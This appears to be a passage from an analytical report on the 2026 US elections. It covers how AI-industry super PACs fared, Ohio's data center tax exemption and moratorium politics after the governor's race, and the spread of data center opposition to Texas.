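The super PAC network behind Build American AI did poorly in the general election. It spent the most in South Carolina, where two of its super PACs put $4.8 million into supporting Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate. Stan reports that her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Hashim considers this the only competitive race the network entered. Most of the rest of its roughly $10 million in general election spending went to safe seats, so counting its winners would overstate its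 influence.

Leading the Future had earlier helped to defeat Alex Bores in New York, but that success was limited. A rival network that favors stricter AI rules spent about $15 million supporting Bores, nearly twice what Leading the Future spent against him, and the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In November, most Republicans supported by either network lost. A bad year for Republicans is a more likely explanation than the merits of either side's ads.

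Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future ended the cycle with just over $20 million, according to Stan. Build American AI probably has much more, since the known advertising in three states cost only about a tenth of the $50 million it reported in August. It said it planned to expand as legislatures prepared for 2027, and the election gave it little reason to stop. It can also spend on future races through its new super PAC, Building the Future.

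### What comes next in Ohio

Governor DeWine's pause on new sales tax exemptions lasts until he leaves office in January 2027. Acton will then decide whether to continue it. She campaigned on limiting the tax breaks and on a moratorium for projects that don't meet her conditions, so a return to the old policy seems unlikely.

Republicans kept control of the legislature, but with a smaller majority. They lost 12 seats in the Ohio House, leaving them with about 53 of 99, short of the 60 needed to override a veto. Acton can therefore block a data center bill unless some Democrats vote to override her. The most likely agreement is to end exemptions for new projects, which both House Republicans and Democrats called for before the election. House Bill 646 expires at the end of December if lawmakers don't pass it, and supporters of its electricity and water rules would then need a new bill.

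Conserve Ohio still hopes to put its constitutional amendment on the ballot in November 2027, but the election's record turnout made that harder, as Kasler (2026) explains in *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers*. The number of signatures required is a tenth of the votes for governor, so it rises from about 413,000 to about 468,000. In June the group had fewer than 77,000 signatures.

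Companies may change their plans before any of this happens. According to Hashim, Goldman Sachs warned investors the morning after the election to expect short-term moratoria that could affect about 45% of planned growth in US data center capacity. The forecast was national and didn't identify particular projects in Ohio.

### The Republican committee's warning

In its August memo, the National Republican Senatorial Committee warned AI companies that if Husted lost and data centers got the blame, politicians elsewhere would avoid them and the campaign against them would spread. Husted lost, many commentators blamed data centers, and much of what the committee predicted is happening. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that in Texas, Senator-elect James Talarico wants to end a state sales tax exemption projected to cost nearly $3.3 billion.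 The state's next governor, Gina Hinojosa, had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions.

But opposition was spreading well before Husted lost. Talarico and Hinojosa campaigned on the issue at the same time as Brown, and Texas's Republican governor had already paused some approvals. One count found fewer than 20 local moratoria in Ohio in June, and by mid-September there were more than 125. Both of Ohio's candidates for governor had endorsed some kind of pause before the committee wrote its memo. The committee was right about where public policy was heading, but Husted's defeat looks more like one result of the backlash than its cause.
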